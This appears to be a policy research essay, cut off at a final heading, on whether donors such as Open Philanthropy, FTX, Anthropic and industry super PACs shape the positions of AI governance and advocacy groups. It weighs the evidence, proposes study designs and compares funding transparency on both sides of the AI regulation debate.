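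Research on climate politics looks at organisations more like think tanks. Farrell (2015), *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, analysed 40,785 texts produced from 1993 to 2013 by 164 American organisations that cast doubt on climate science. Organisations with corporate funding wrote about somewhat different themes from the others. For example, they gave more space over time to claims that climate change is part of a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide is good for the planet.

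In a companion paper, *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, Farrell mapped the ties between these organisations and 4,556 people, and recorded which organisations had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations. Recipients were more central in the network, and their language was closer to newspaper coverage, even after he allowed for their assets, age, type and mission. But their centrality did not depend on how much money they had received. He concludes that a tie to one of these donors brought an organisation into a small, well-connected circle.

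The donors could also have picked organisations that were already well connected. Farrell did not compare organisations before and after their first corporate gift, so his results fit either explanation. Similar language could mean the organisations were following the news instead of influencing it. Every organisation in the sample already doubted climate science, so the data cannot show whether money made any of them doubt it. At most, they can show that money affected which arguments the organisations preferred. A later paper, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, tried to link donors to specific claims by conservative think tanks, but gaps in the funding data left only 14 observations.

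For AI, the best-known figures concern universities. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined the computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58 per cent) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. The number rises to 32 when past jobs at the companies and graduate funding from them are included.

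The figures show how common such money is but not its effect, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Their tables also suggest that companies were not giving ethicists special attention. Among all professors who worked on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding (also 58 per cent) had direct grants or awards. Another 16 ethics researchers did not publish enough about their funding to be classified. If none of them had company money, the share among ethics researchers would be 39 per cent.

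Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence research, and they do not question the integrity of individual professors. They base their concern on the history of the tobacco industry, whose motives became public through lawsuits. The industry's Council for Tobacco Research rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. Most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and some went to projects that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Many of the scientists it funded did good work. The industry could affect the whole body of research without corrupting any of them, by choosing which questions to fund.

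### Donors with nothing to sell

Most of this evidence concerns companies, and a foundation's interests are different. A drug company can profit from a false result that favours its drug, but a foundation that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe gains nothing from a false warning and will have wasted its money if the danger is elsewhere. A sincere donor should therefore want to know if its beliefs are wrong. This is the best reason to expect less pressure from a safety funder than from a company.

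But sincere donors can still dislike bad news, especially about a cause they have supported for years. Grantees may also depend more on a foundation than on a company. Save the Children could survive without Coca-Cola, but an AI policy group that gets most of its budget from one safety funder might close within months of losing it. Such a group has more reason to keep its donor happy, even if the donor never asks for anything. The company studies therefore don't show whether foundations have a smaller or larger effect than companies, but they suggest examining what groups choose to study and when they speak, as well as the opinions they state.

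The NAACP's early history is a closer parallel, because its donor was a foundation that supported its cause. In the early twentieth century the NAACP campaigned against lynching and mob violence. Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the left-wing Garland Fund used its money to steer the organisation away from that work and towards education. In a post quoted by the University of Washington, Francis wrote that the fund had influence because it "had so much to offer the cash-strapped NAACP".

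The work on education eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that many people, Francis included, like the "celebratory story" in which a foundation and a civil rights group joined forces to change history. She thinks it is inaccurate because it leaves out the fund's power over the group's priorities. The money changed what the NAACP worked on, but the organisation still opposed lynching, so a researcher who compared its stated positions before and after the grants would have found nothing wrong.

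Francis studies one funding relationship and doesn't compare the NAACP with a similar organisation that went unfunded. The NAACP's leaders might have turned to education anyway, for instance because they thought they could win in court. But her account shows that a friendly donor can greatly influence a movement without asking anyone to say something they don't believe. Deborah Raji makes a similar complaint about priorities when she worries that talk of extinction will crowd out work on bias and privacy.

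### The evidence on AI governance groups

Critics and defenders of the safety funders have offered evidence that supports some of the explanations better than others, but it does not isolate the effect of a grant on what a group says.

Some grants clearly went to people who already agreed with the funder. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligent machines long before Open Philanthropy funded his institute, so the grants cannot have caused the warnings. Holden Karnofsky had at first declined to recommend a grant to the institute, so it was the donor who changed. Jason Matheny was a prominent effective altruist before RAND received its 2023 grants for AI and biosecurity.

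There is also good evidence that money keeps groups open and lets them do more. Alexander Berger says that organisations like Redwood Research would not exist without philanthropy, and CSET relied on Open Philanthropy from the start. The Center for AI Policy closed when its funders turned it down. Its closure removed an advocate for strict rules, but it doesn't show that donors wanted to eliminate a view they disliked, since Open Philanthropy had praised the Center's policy ideas.

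According to Shazeda Ahmed, some computer science professors took FTX grants without asking what the donor believed, so the money may have moved them towards safety research without changing their beliefs. Confirming this would require comparing their publications before and after the grants.

The evidence of self-censorship is mostly testimony. Dustin Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, and Oliver Habryka believed that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Good Ventures. Neither gave an example of a group softening or withholding a report. The critics also haven't documented a case of a safety funder dictating a policy position. The closest case is the Future of Life Institute's grant to the Center for Humane Technology, which was partly for "messaging cohesion", but the published description doesn't show that the institute chose the message.

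This evidence does not show that selection is common and self-censorship rare. Grants, old essays and closures leave public records, but a researcher who deletes a sentence from a draft leaves none and has good reason to keep quiet about it. The tobacco industry's methods became clear only after courts forced it to release its documents.

The company studies apply more directly when AI companies give the money. Anthropic has paid for advocacy through Public First Action, and it has a commercial interest in the rules that result. A researcher could use Bertrand and colleagues' method on gifts from AI companies wherever the company and the recipient comment on the same federal rule. However, the method would miss many gifts because it relies on the tax returns of company foundations, which do not list a company's direct gifts or its employees' private donations.

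### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would follow AI governance groups over several years and compare those whose funding changed with similar groups whose funding did not. Researchers would collect the groups' reports, testimony and public comments. Readers who did not know a document's author, donor or date would record its subject, what it recommended (such as licences, compulsory tests or no new rules) and whether it criticised a safety funder or a company in which a funder had invested.

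The sample would have to include groups that closed, because a sample of only those still operating would miss the survival effect and make the field look more united than it had been. The community's *Map of AI Safety* lists discontinued projects and would be a useful starting point.

Suppose 40 per cent of the funded groups' documents recommended binding rules before their grants and 60 per cent did so afterwards. Over the same years, the share in similar groups without new grants rose from 35 to 50 per cent, perhaps because AI had become more capable. The estimated effect of the grants is the difference between the two changes:

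$$(60 - 40) - (50 - 35) = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

A critic who looked only at the funded groups would blame the donor for the full 20-point rise. Someone who compared the two sets of groups only after the grants would find a 10-point gap, half of which already existed. The five-point estimate of the grants' effect is right only if both sets would have changed by the same amount without the grants. The researchers could partly test this by checking whether the two sets moved together in earlier years.

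New grants are a weak test of whether money changes positions, because donors choose when to make them. A donor may fund a think tank because it is already becoming more worried about AI. The think tank would probably have kept changing without the grant, and researchers would wrongly attribute the change to the money. A group may also adjust its reports while it is preparing an application, so the record should begin at least two years before the grant. Researchers could also test, as Bertrand and colleagues did, whether future grants seem to predict present positions. If they do, something other than the money explains the link.

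It would be better to study groups that lost money. Good Ventures withdrew from some areas in 2024, which offers one way to do this, but it chose those areas partly because of the work the groups were doing, and the cuts were small and never listed in public. Its decision in October 2025 to consider more right-of-centre projects and research on digital minds would allow a test in the opposite direction. If existing grantees had been avoiding these subjects to please the donor, some should have taken them up soon afterwards, whereas little would have changed if they had no interest in them.

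The collapse of FTX in November 2022 allows a cleaner comparison. Groups lost promised grants because of a fraud unrelated to their reports, so researchers could compare them with groups that did similar work but relied on other donors. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, but that affected both sets of groups. The scandal is a more serious problem because it embarrassed people associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, and his former grantees may have changed their language to protect their reputations. Researchers would need to separate changes in vocabulary, such as dropping the words "effective altruism", from changes in the policies that groups recommended.

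Researchers could also compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one, since groups with almost the same ratings should be similar in most other ways. Jaan Tallinn's fund already asks a panel of evaluators to rate applications, so researchers could use its private records if the fund agreed to share them. This would be harder with funders that do not score applications. Jason Green-Lowe complained that the funders that rejected the Center for AI Policy did not score theirs.

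The results could distinguish between most of the explanations. If groups that lost FTX money published less but recommended the same things, the money had subsidised their work. If they recommended the same things but moved to other subjects, the money had influenced which subjects they worked on. If they began to criticise safety funders or the companies those funders had invested in, they had probably been holding back before. If neither their output nor their positions changed, the donor had mostly found groups that already agreed and could manage without the money.

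Published documents would still miss much of the self-censorship, since a group that loses one safety funder usually hopes to attract another. An anonymous survey could help measure it. Half of the staff in the field, chosen at random, would see four harmless statements about their work and report only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I have softened criticism of a funder." If the first half reported 1.9 true statements on average and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 would suggest that about 30 per cent had softened their criticism, without any individual having admitted it. The method needs several hundred respondents to give a useful estimate.

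The small size of the field also limits the main comparison. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to money, the share of a group's documents in favour of binding rules typically drifts by about 20 percentage points, measured as a standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points at the usual level of significance, the researchers would need roughly

$$2 \times \left(\frac{2.8 \times 20}{10}\right)^2 \approx 63$$

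groups whose funding changed and another 63 for comparison. For an effect of five points, they would need about 251 of each, probably more policy groups than the field has. A study that found nothing could therefore show that donors do not move groups' positions by large amounts, but it could easily miss a small and steady influence.

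## Whether groups with the same funder take the same positions

Comparing the positions that groups have already taken is cheaper than a study of that size, but rougher. If donors dictated conclusions, their grantees would agree with one another more than groups with similar worries but different funders do. Agreement alone shows little, because people who fear the same danger often support the same laws.

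Suppose 90 per cent of groups that fear severe AI risks would support a certain safety bill whoever paid them. Ten such groups, picked at random, would all support it with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

A critic who found ten grantees in unanimous support would have found something that happens about a third of the time without any pressure from a donor. Now suppose such groups are evenly divided on a second bill. The chance that all ten take the same side is

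$$2 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.2\%$$

If the groups all took the same position on the second bill, that would need an explanation, although they might just have talked to each other. The best questions for this test are therefore ones on which people who fear advanced AI disagree.

### Eleven organisations on five questions

The table covers two California bills, federal preemption (a national law that overrides state laws), the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026, and calls in 2026 to slow AI development. The first six organisations have received money from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or Tallinn's fund. A blank means no public position is documented here, not that the organisation is neutral.

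| Organisation | Safety funder | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Preemption in general | 2026 draft | Slowing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund | Co-sponsor | | | | |
| Encode | Tallinn's fund, Future of Life Institute | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor | Against | Against its preemption | Helped organise the July letter |
| Future of Life Institute | Open Philanthropy, in part | | For | | | |
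| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | | For | | | |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Good Ventures | | | Against | Against its preemption | |
| PauseAI | Tallinn's fund | | | | | Wants a pause |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Not established | | | | Against | |
| AI Now Institute | None known | | | | Against | |
| Economic Security California Action | None known | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor | | Against | |
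| R Street Institute | None known | Against | | For (a fellow's testimony) | | |
| Business Software Alliance | None known | | Against | | For | |

Chip export controls would have been a useful sixth question, but the groups cannot be compared individually on it. Matsakis reported only that "some of the groups" among Washington's new AI think tanks wanted tighter limits on sales to China, and did not name them.

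No two of the six grantees took opposite sides on any of these questions. This is weaker support for the critics than it seems, because Encode also agrees with Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with no known safety funder, on all three questions that both addressed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee names both groups as co-sponsors of SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and the two sponsored SB 53 together a year later.

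SB 53 is also a poor test because so many kinds of group supported it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 56 registered supporters, three of which are Encode under different names. The list includes the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, as well as the University of California, a council of iron workers, parents' groups and Anthropic. The safety researchers' donor isn't needed to explain their support for a bill that iron workers also supported.

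The list may also be out of date. It includes the Center for AI Policy, which had run out of money months earlier, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after late amendments. By then, the bill's author had dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, called the resulting bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

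Opponents of these bills agreed with each other too. R Street, NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Bay Area Council signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Some objections came from groups outside the industry's trade associations. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development but feared that the bill would harm people who build and share open models. If EleutherAI, a nonprofit that does AI research, had a safety grant at the time, its objection would show a split among grantees. Its funding in 2024 is not established, so the objection can't be counted as evidence of one.

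### The Great American AI Act

The 2026 draft is a better test because it offered safety groups something they wanted in exchange for a concession some of them might have accepted. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, Congress would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

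A group that cared only about catastrophe might have taken that deal. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". His group's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* describes a petition drive it ran against preemption with Encode, Public Citizen and others. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed it. His group then signed a much harsher letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, which asks Congress to reject the draft and dismisses everything in it except preemption as "wrapping". The AI Now Institute, Public Citizen, several unions and many child safety groups also signed.

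Charlie Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI and calls himself "an AI safety guy", took a different position. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but harmful on balance as written. He wanted the preemption narrowed and thought many critics were rejecting the whole approach too quickly. He particularly valued the plan to license independent auditors. An Illinois law will require audits once it takes effect, but companies will choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could set standards and revoke licences. Leicht, who thinks the main safety groups share one tactical outlook, liked the draft more than Bullock did.

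Neither man's article settles whether grantees disagree, since both give personal views and Bullock does not name his institute's funders. Bullock explains why someone worried mainly about catastrophe might vote no. Courts often look at what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. When California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Bullock expects judges to treat AI laws similarly. A state rule about how a finished model may behave could be struck down if a company can obey it only by changing how it trains the model. The draft could then block stronger safety laws that states might pass in 2027 or 2028. The Check My Ads letter makes nearly the same argument, with the example of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

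Shared concern about severe risk can therefore explain the opposition, but not all the arguments. According to Rocco, in *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also attacked the White House's preemption plan for failing children, creators and communities. Leicht attributes these concerns, which go well beyond catastrophe, to the allies that safety groups had gained while fighting an earlier ban on state AI laws. That alliance was large, with Encode counting more than 150 organisations and 850 parents behind five open letters it led in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

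Donors' instructions are a weaker explanation. A safety funder who cared only about severe risk and dictated policy would have had some reason to favour the trade. The funders may, like their grantees, have expected a better offer later, but nobody has shown who persuaded whom. Anthropic, which finances an advocacy group that Carson co-founded, wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that the federal government would ideally handle the safety of advanced AI. Carson spent the following summer defending the states. The two views are compatible, but someone taking instructions from Anthropic would be unlikely to choose that emphasis.

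Two members of Congress with a contributor in common also disagreed. The Stanford Review had put Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte on its map because Anthropic ranked high among their campaign contributors. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Obernolte co-wrote the draft, while Lieu and his fellow chairs of a Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

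Groups with no known safety funding divided more predictably. The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 53 but backed the draft, even though Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency rules copy SB 53 almost word for word. One likely reason is that the federal rules would have replaced the state ones. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also welcomed the draft's main structure in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado, 2026).

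### How far to slow down

Grantees differ more about slowing AI than the table can show. PauseAI wants companies to stop training more powerful models. The employees' letter that Encode helped to organise asked only for human oversight. The Center for AI Policy, another group that Tallinn's fund had supported, wanted audits but no pause. All three positions would limit AI companies, but to very different degrees.

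Before the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Open Philanthropy's staff spent time finding more people to sign it. This is a documented case of a funder working to make a grantee's message look widely supported. The signatories may all have believed the statement, but a reader who assumed they had all signed unprompted would have been slightly misled.

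### Grantees who criticise AI companies

In January 2025, Luke Muehlhauser posted 32 links to examples of criticism, which a colleague had collected. Six lead to posts by Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI. One leads to an essay on Anthropic's research into how its models work, which matters because Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Another leads to the Future of Life Institute's 2024 safety index, for which several grantees graded the companies.

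The two journalists included by mistake were Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel of Vox's Future Perfect. The reader who questioned Piper's inclusion also questioned that of Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, recalling that the centre had once avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had supported the centre before and would consider doing so again.

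The corrected list still refutes the claim that a grant buys silence about AI companies. It is less useful for estimating how often grantees criticise the companies, because it is what Muehlhauser called a convenience sample and does not include the grantees who said nothing. He had also claimed that several grantees criticise the companies in official communications, but 29 of the 32 links go to individual accounts on X. Those posts show that employees felt free to complain under their own names, but an organisation takes a larger risk when it puts the same complaint in a report or testimony.

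### What the record leaves out

Only 20 of the table's 55 cells contain a position. Some groups have little reason to comment on every bill, such as Redwood Research, which mostly studies how to control AI systems. But others might keep quiet to avoid a quarrel with their allies or their donor. If six of ten grantees opposed a bill and the four who liked it kept quiet for that reason, the public record would show six against and none in favour, and a critic would wrongly conclude that the grantees all agreed.

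Open Philanthropy's staff have said that people often ask what they think of a planned action, and that they reply if they think it might do harm. This is ordinary advice between colleagues, but a grantee may find it hard to ignore when it comes from the organisation that recommends its next grant. If the grantee drops the plan, there is no public statement for a researcher to count.

People in the field disagree about how much pressure there is to conform. The pseudonymous critic titotal has described "massive social pressure" among effective altruists to take arguments for AI catastrophe seriously. Another sceptic answered that nobody had censored or maligned him, though people had largely ignored his arguments. Being ignored could have a similar effect on what people write.

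A donor can also fund disagreement within limits it has chosen. Muehlhauser says that grantees often argue for different policies, and sometimes nearly opposite ones. An Open Philanthropy employee thought the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, had complemented each other in Europe. The institute's call for a pause started a public debate, which gave officials some context when The Future Society talked to them about policy. A donor that funds both a group that campaigns publicly and one that talks to officials for this reason intends them to differ.

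The range of views a funder supports matters more than the number of different views within that range. A foundation could fund one group that favours audits, one that favours licences and one that favours a pause. The groups may argue fiercely, and an outsider may conclude that the foundation welcomes debate, even though it has funded nobody who thinks the rules should stay as they are. Open Philanthropy supported a wider range than that, including some people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. The share of its money that went to them is a better measure of that range than the fact that it funded some of them, but Muehlhauser gave no figure.

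### More than two camps

The comparison is misleading if it assumes only two sides, one worried about extinction and the other about present harms, though that division has some basis. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and researchers who study bias and surveillance objected that it distracted from damage AI companies were already doing. Bristow and colleagues trace much of this quarrel to a factual disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. They also see a difference in values, with one side tending to want the most good for the most people, including future generations, and the other giving priority to those who are worst off now.

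But Bristow and colleagues argue that these two stereotypes leave out a great many people, among them security specialists, libertarians, open-source developers, start-up investors and people outside the rich countries. Five yes-or-no questions allow

$$2^5 = 32$$

combinations of answers, and two camps would account for only two of them. Real answers are correlated, so most of the 32 will be rare. Even a few common exceptions make it risky to infer a group's position on preemption from its position on extinction.

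The disputes over the two bills include several exceptions. The AI Now Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI are stereotyped differently but signed the same letter. Bullock and Steinhauser both fear catastrophe but disagreed about whether to amend the draft or reject it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made a complaint that could have come from a safety group. They said SB 53 covered too little because it exempted small developers whose models might be just as dangerous as those of large ones.

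## Whether groups on all sides are held to the same standard

When people from different political camps agree about AI, critics sometimes suspect that a donor arranged it. In 2026 they said this about Humans First, a campaign for stricter AI controls, chaired by a prominent Trump supporter. One way to check such a suspicion is to ask who funds and runs the group, then ask the same about the groups its critics favour.

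### Humans First

Humans First began at the Center for AI Safety. Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, says he started discussing the idea with the Center's leaders in the summer of 2025, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. In January 2026 the Center's managing director, Oliver Zhang, and a colleague incorporated the group in California. It launched in March as a nonpartisan movement. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, led its right wing.

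That month about 75 people attended one of its meetings in a Manhattan church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC that the Center had incubated the group and given it a loan, to be repaid from donations. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from the major AI companies and their investors, which, taken literally, would include Anthropic.

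Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks shared an essay by Jordan Schachtel, the publisher of The Dossier, and called Humans First "a censorship power play". In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel argued that conservatives distrusted effective altruist institutions, so the movement needed "a vehicle that didn't look like it came from them". In his account, Allen's role was to make the group credible on the right. Allen told NBC, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." The Center had accepted more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy between November 2022 and early 2024, but replied that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

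In April, Humans First dropped its nonpartisan structure. Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, became chair, and the progressives were to form a separate organisation. The Dossier took this as proof that the group had always been a front. Kremer gave a practical reason for the change in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), saying that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Allen left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan, which would be odd if his job had been, as alleged, to make it look conservative.

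Bannon's known support is public advocacy. In May he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval," he told Curi and Caputo. They noted that he had been warning about AI and jobs for more than a year. None of these reports describes him as a donor or a manager.

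The accusation is partly true. Employees of a safety charity founded Humans First, lent it money and looked for a conservative to lead half of it. One of the people they asked, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Kremer. So the group did not start as a spontaneous protest by ordinary conservatives. But Allen and Bannon already held strong views about AI, and Ornstein disclosed the loan in the month the group launched. No document or witness supports the Dossier's further claim that donors drafted the message Kremer delivers.

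Kremer told the Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for several years, and that the group had separated from the Center before she joined. In August, however, she told Transformer that the loan was still unpaid, so the separation was incomplete. She would not say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders. Older Open Philanthropy grants may have helped the Center afford the loan, but outsiders cannot establish this.

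The charge returned in July, when Humans First held protests against data centres. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) pointed out that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organised one of them. Humans First had invited local groups to sign up, and Greens who oppose data centres were likely to accept. At a protest in New Jersey, most of the people Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

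Townhall illustrated its article with posts by the Innovation Council, whose own donors are unknown. Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. His readers had good reason to want to know about that job, although it does not make his accusation false, any more than a safety grant makes a warning false.

### Public First Action

Public First Action supports stricter AI rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, launched it in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. As a 501(c)(4), it does not have to name its donors. It has three allied super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both.

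Public First Action's largest known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic barred the group from using either gift to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). By 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million had come from other donors.

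The public can identify the donors of only a small part of that $60 million. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $12.9 million reaching the three super PACs up to late June. Six people at Anthropic gave $3.2 million of this, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. About $8.5 million came from Public First Action, and the super PACs' filings do not show who gave that group the money.

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action could not be spent on elections, which makes the group's other donors more important. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reasoned in April that the first $5.5 million the group passed to its super PACs must have come from those other donors. Voters cannot tell whether the people who paid for the advertisements own shares in Anthropic or in one of its rivals. Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability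 and Transparency" as its top policy issue. The criticism carries more weight because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is on the safety side. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

The restriction may also separate Anthropic from the elections less than it appears to. Suppose a group wants to spend $20 million on policy work and $20 million on candidates, and other donors have given it $20 million to use for anything. Without Anthropic's money, it must split that sum between the two. If Anthropic pays for all the policy work, the group can spend the whole $20 million on candidates without breaking any promise.

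### The groups that oppose strict rules

Leading the Future has been more open about its election money. Its main donors, Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, have been public since its early filings. Citation Needed's *Networks* puts the total raised by its three super PACs at $75.8 million. They reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the network finished the midterms with just over $20 million. It must therefore have spent about $55 million, close to the "at least $54 million" in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

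Its disclosure has gaps too. The law bars government contractors such as the AI company Perplexity from spending on elections, but a legally separate company, Perplex AI, gave $100,000. A newer super PAC linked to the network, Building the Future, reported no donations up to the end of September, then helped spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina.

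The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, gets money from Leading the Future and does not have to disclose any other donors. It launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. According to a Wired report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat.

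Innovation Council Action discloses the least. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched it in March 2026 with Sacks's endorsement and a plan to spend more than $100 million on the midterms. In June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending and reported that a super PAC with the same web address had closed. The group said that reports about its spending plans were still accurate and that the closed PAC had never been part of those plans. After the election, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) still found no sign of the money.

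Hashim also found a Utah company filing that names three directors of Innovation Council Action. Two of them, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. Craft said it is neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

Job titles alone don't show that Humans First or Innovation Council Action is a front. Anyone who thinks Humans First is one because of two Center for AI Safety employees should also suspect that Innovation Council Action is a front for Craft, and anyone who considers Craft's denial sufficient should accept the Center's too. The filing does show that people close to Sacks were directing a group with secret donors in the same year that he attacked Humans First.

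| Group | Who runs it | Money by the end of the midterms | Known sources | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First | Amy Kremer | No figure published | Loan from the Center for AI Safety | Size of the loan; any other donors |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart | Says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms | $40 million from Anthropic, not for elections; named donors to the super PACs | Most other donors to the nonprofit |
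| Leading the Future and its super PACs | Strategists including a former aide to Chuck Schumer | Spent at least $54 million | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million | Little about the main super PACs' donors |
| Build American AI | Nathan Leamer | $10 million campaign | Leading the Future | Any other donors |
| Innovation Council Action | Taylor Budowich; directors include two Craft executives | Planned $100 million; no recorded election spending | None | All donors |

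The groups' openness in this table does not depend on which side they are on. Leading the Future told voters more about its election money than Public First Action did, and Public First Action told them more than Innovation Council Action did.

Spending totals for the whole contest vary. The two networks' figures add up to about $117 million, while Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate races. Part of the difference is spending on state races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates were elected, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, where the candidates would probably have won anyway.

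### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that opposed its plan to become a conventional business, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, was suing to stop the change, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to try to find out who was backing its critics. It suspected that Musk was supporting some of them.

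OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for documents about any role Musk had played in founding the group, and for its communications with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said there were none. OpenAI had some reason to ask, because Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Encode also receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk helped fund early on. The link is weak, since his gift was ten years old and a small part of the institute's wealth, but it makes a question about funding reasonable.

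Other demands had little to do with funding. The recipients said OpenAI wanted private communications about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring. The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, received its subpoena in August. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the subpoena covered all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. A donor list would have shown whether Musk funded the group. The communications could reveal to OpenAI which former employees had spoken to Johnston, and that could discourage others from talking.

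OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was gathering evidence for an existing case and had not sued the nonprofits. He also wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" appeared around the time Musk sued, which raised "transparency questions". Johnston answered that the group was 19 months old, had never taken Musk's money, and would have said so if anyone had asked. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project, and that Johnston blamed publicity about the case. The San Francisco Foundation said it received its subpoena after leading a petition that asked California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring.

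Leading the Future launched in the same month that Johnston received his subpoena, with OpenAI's president among its backers. If nonprofits that criticise OpenAI should publish a list of their donors, so should Build American AI, which Leading the Future helps to fund.

### Belief and profit as motives

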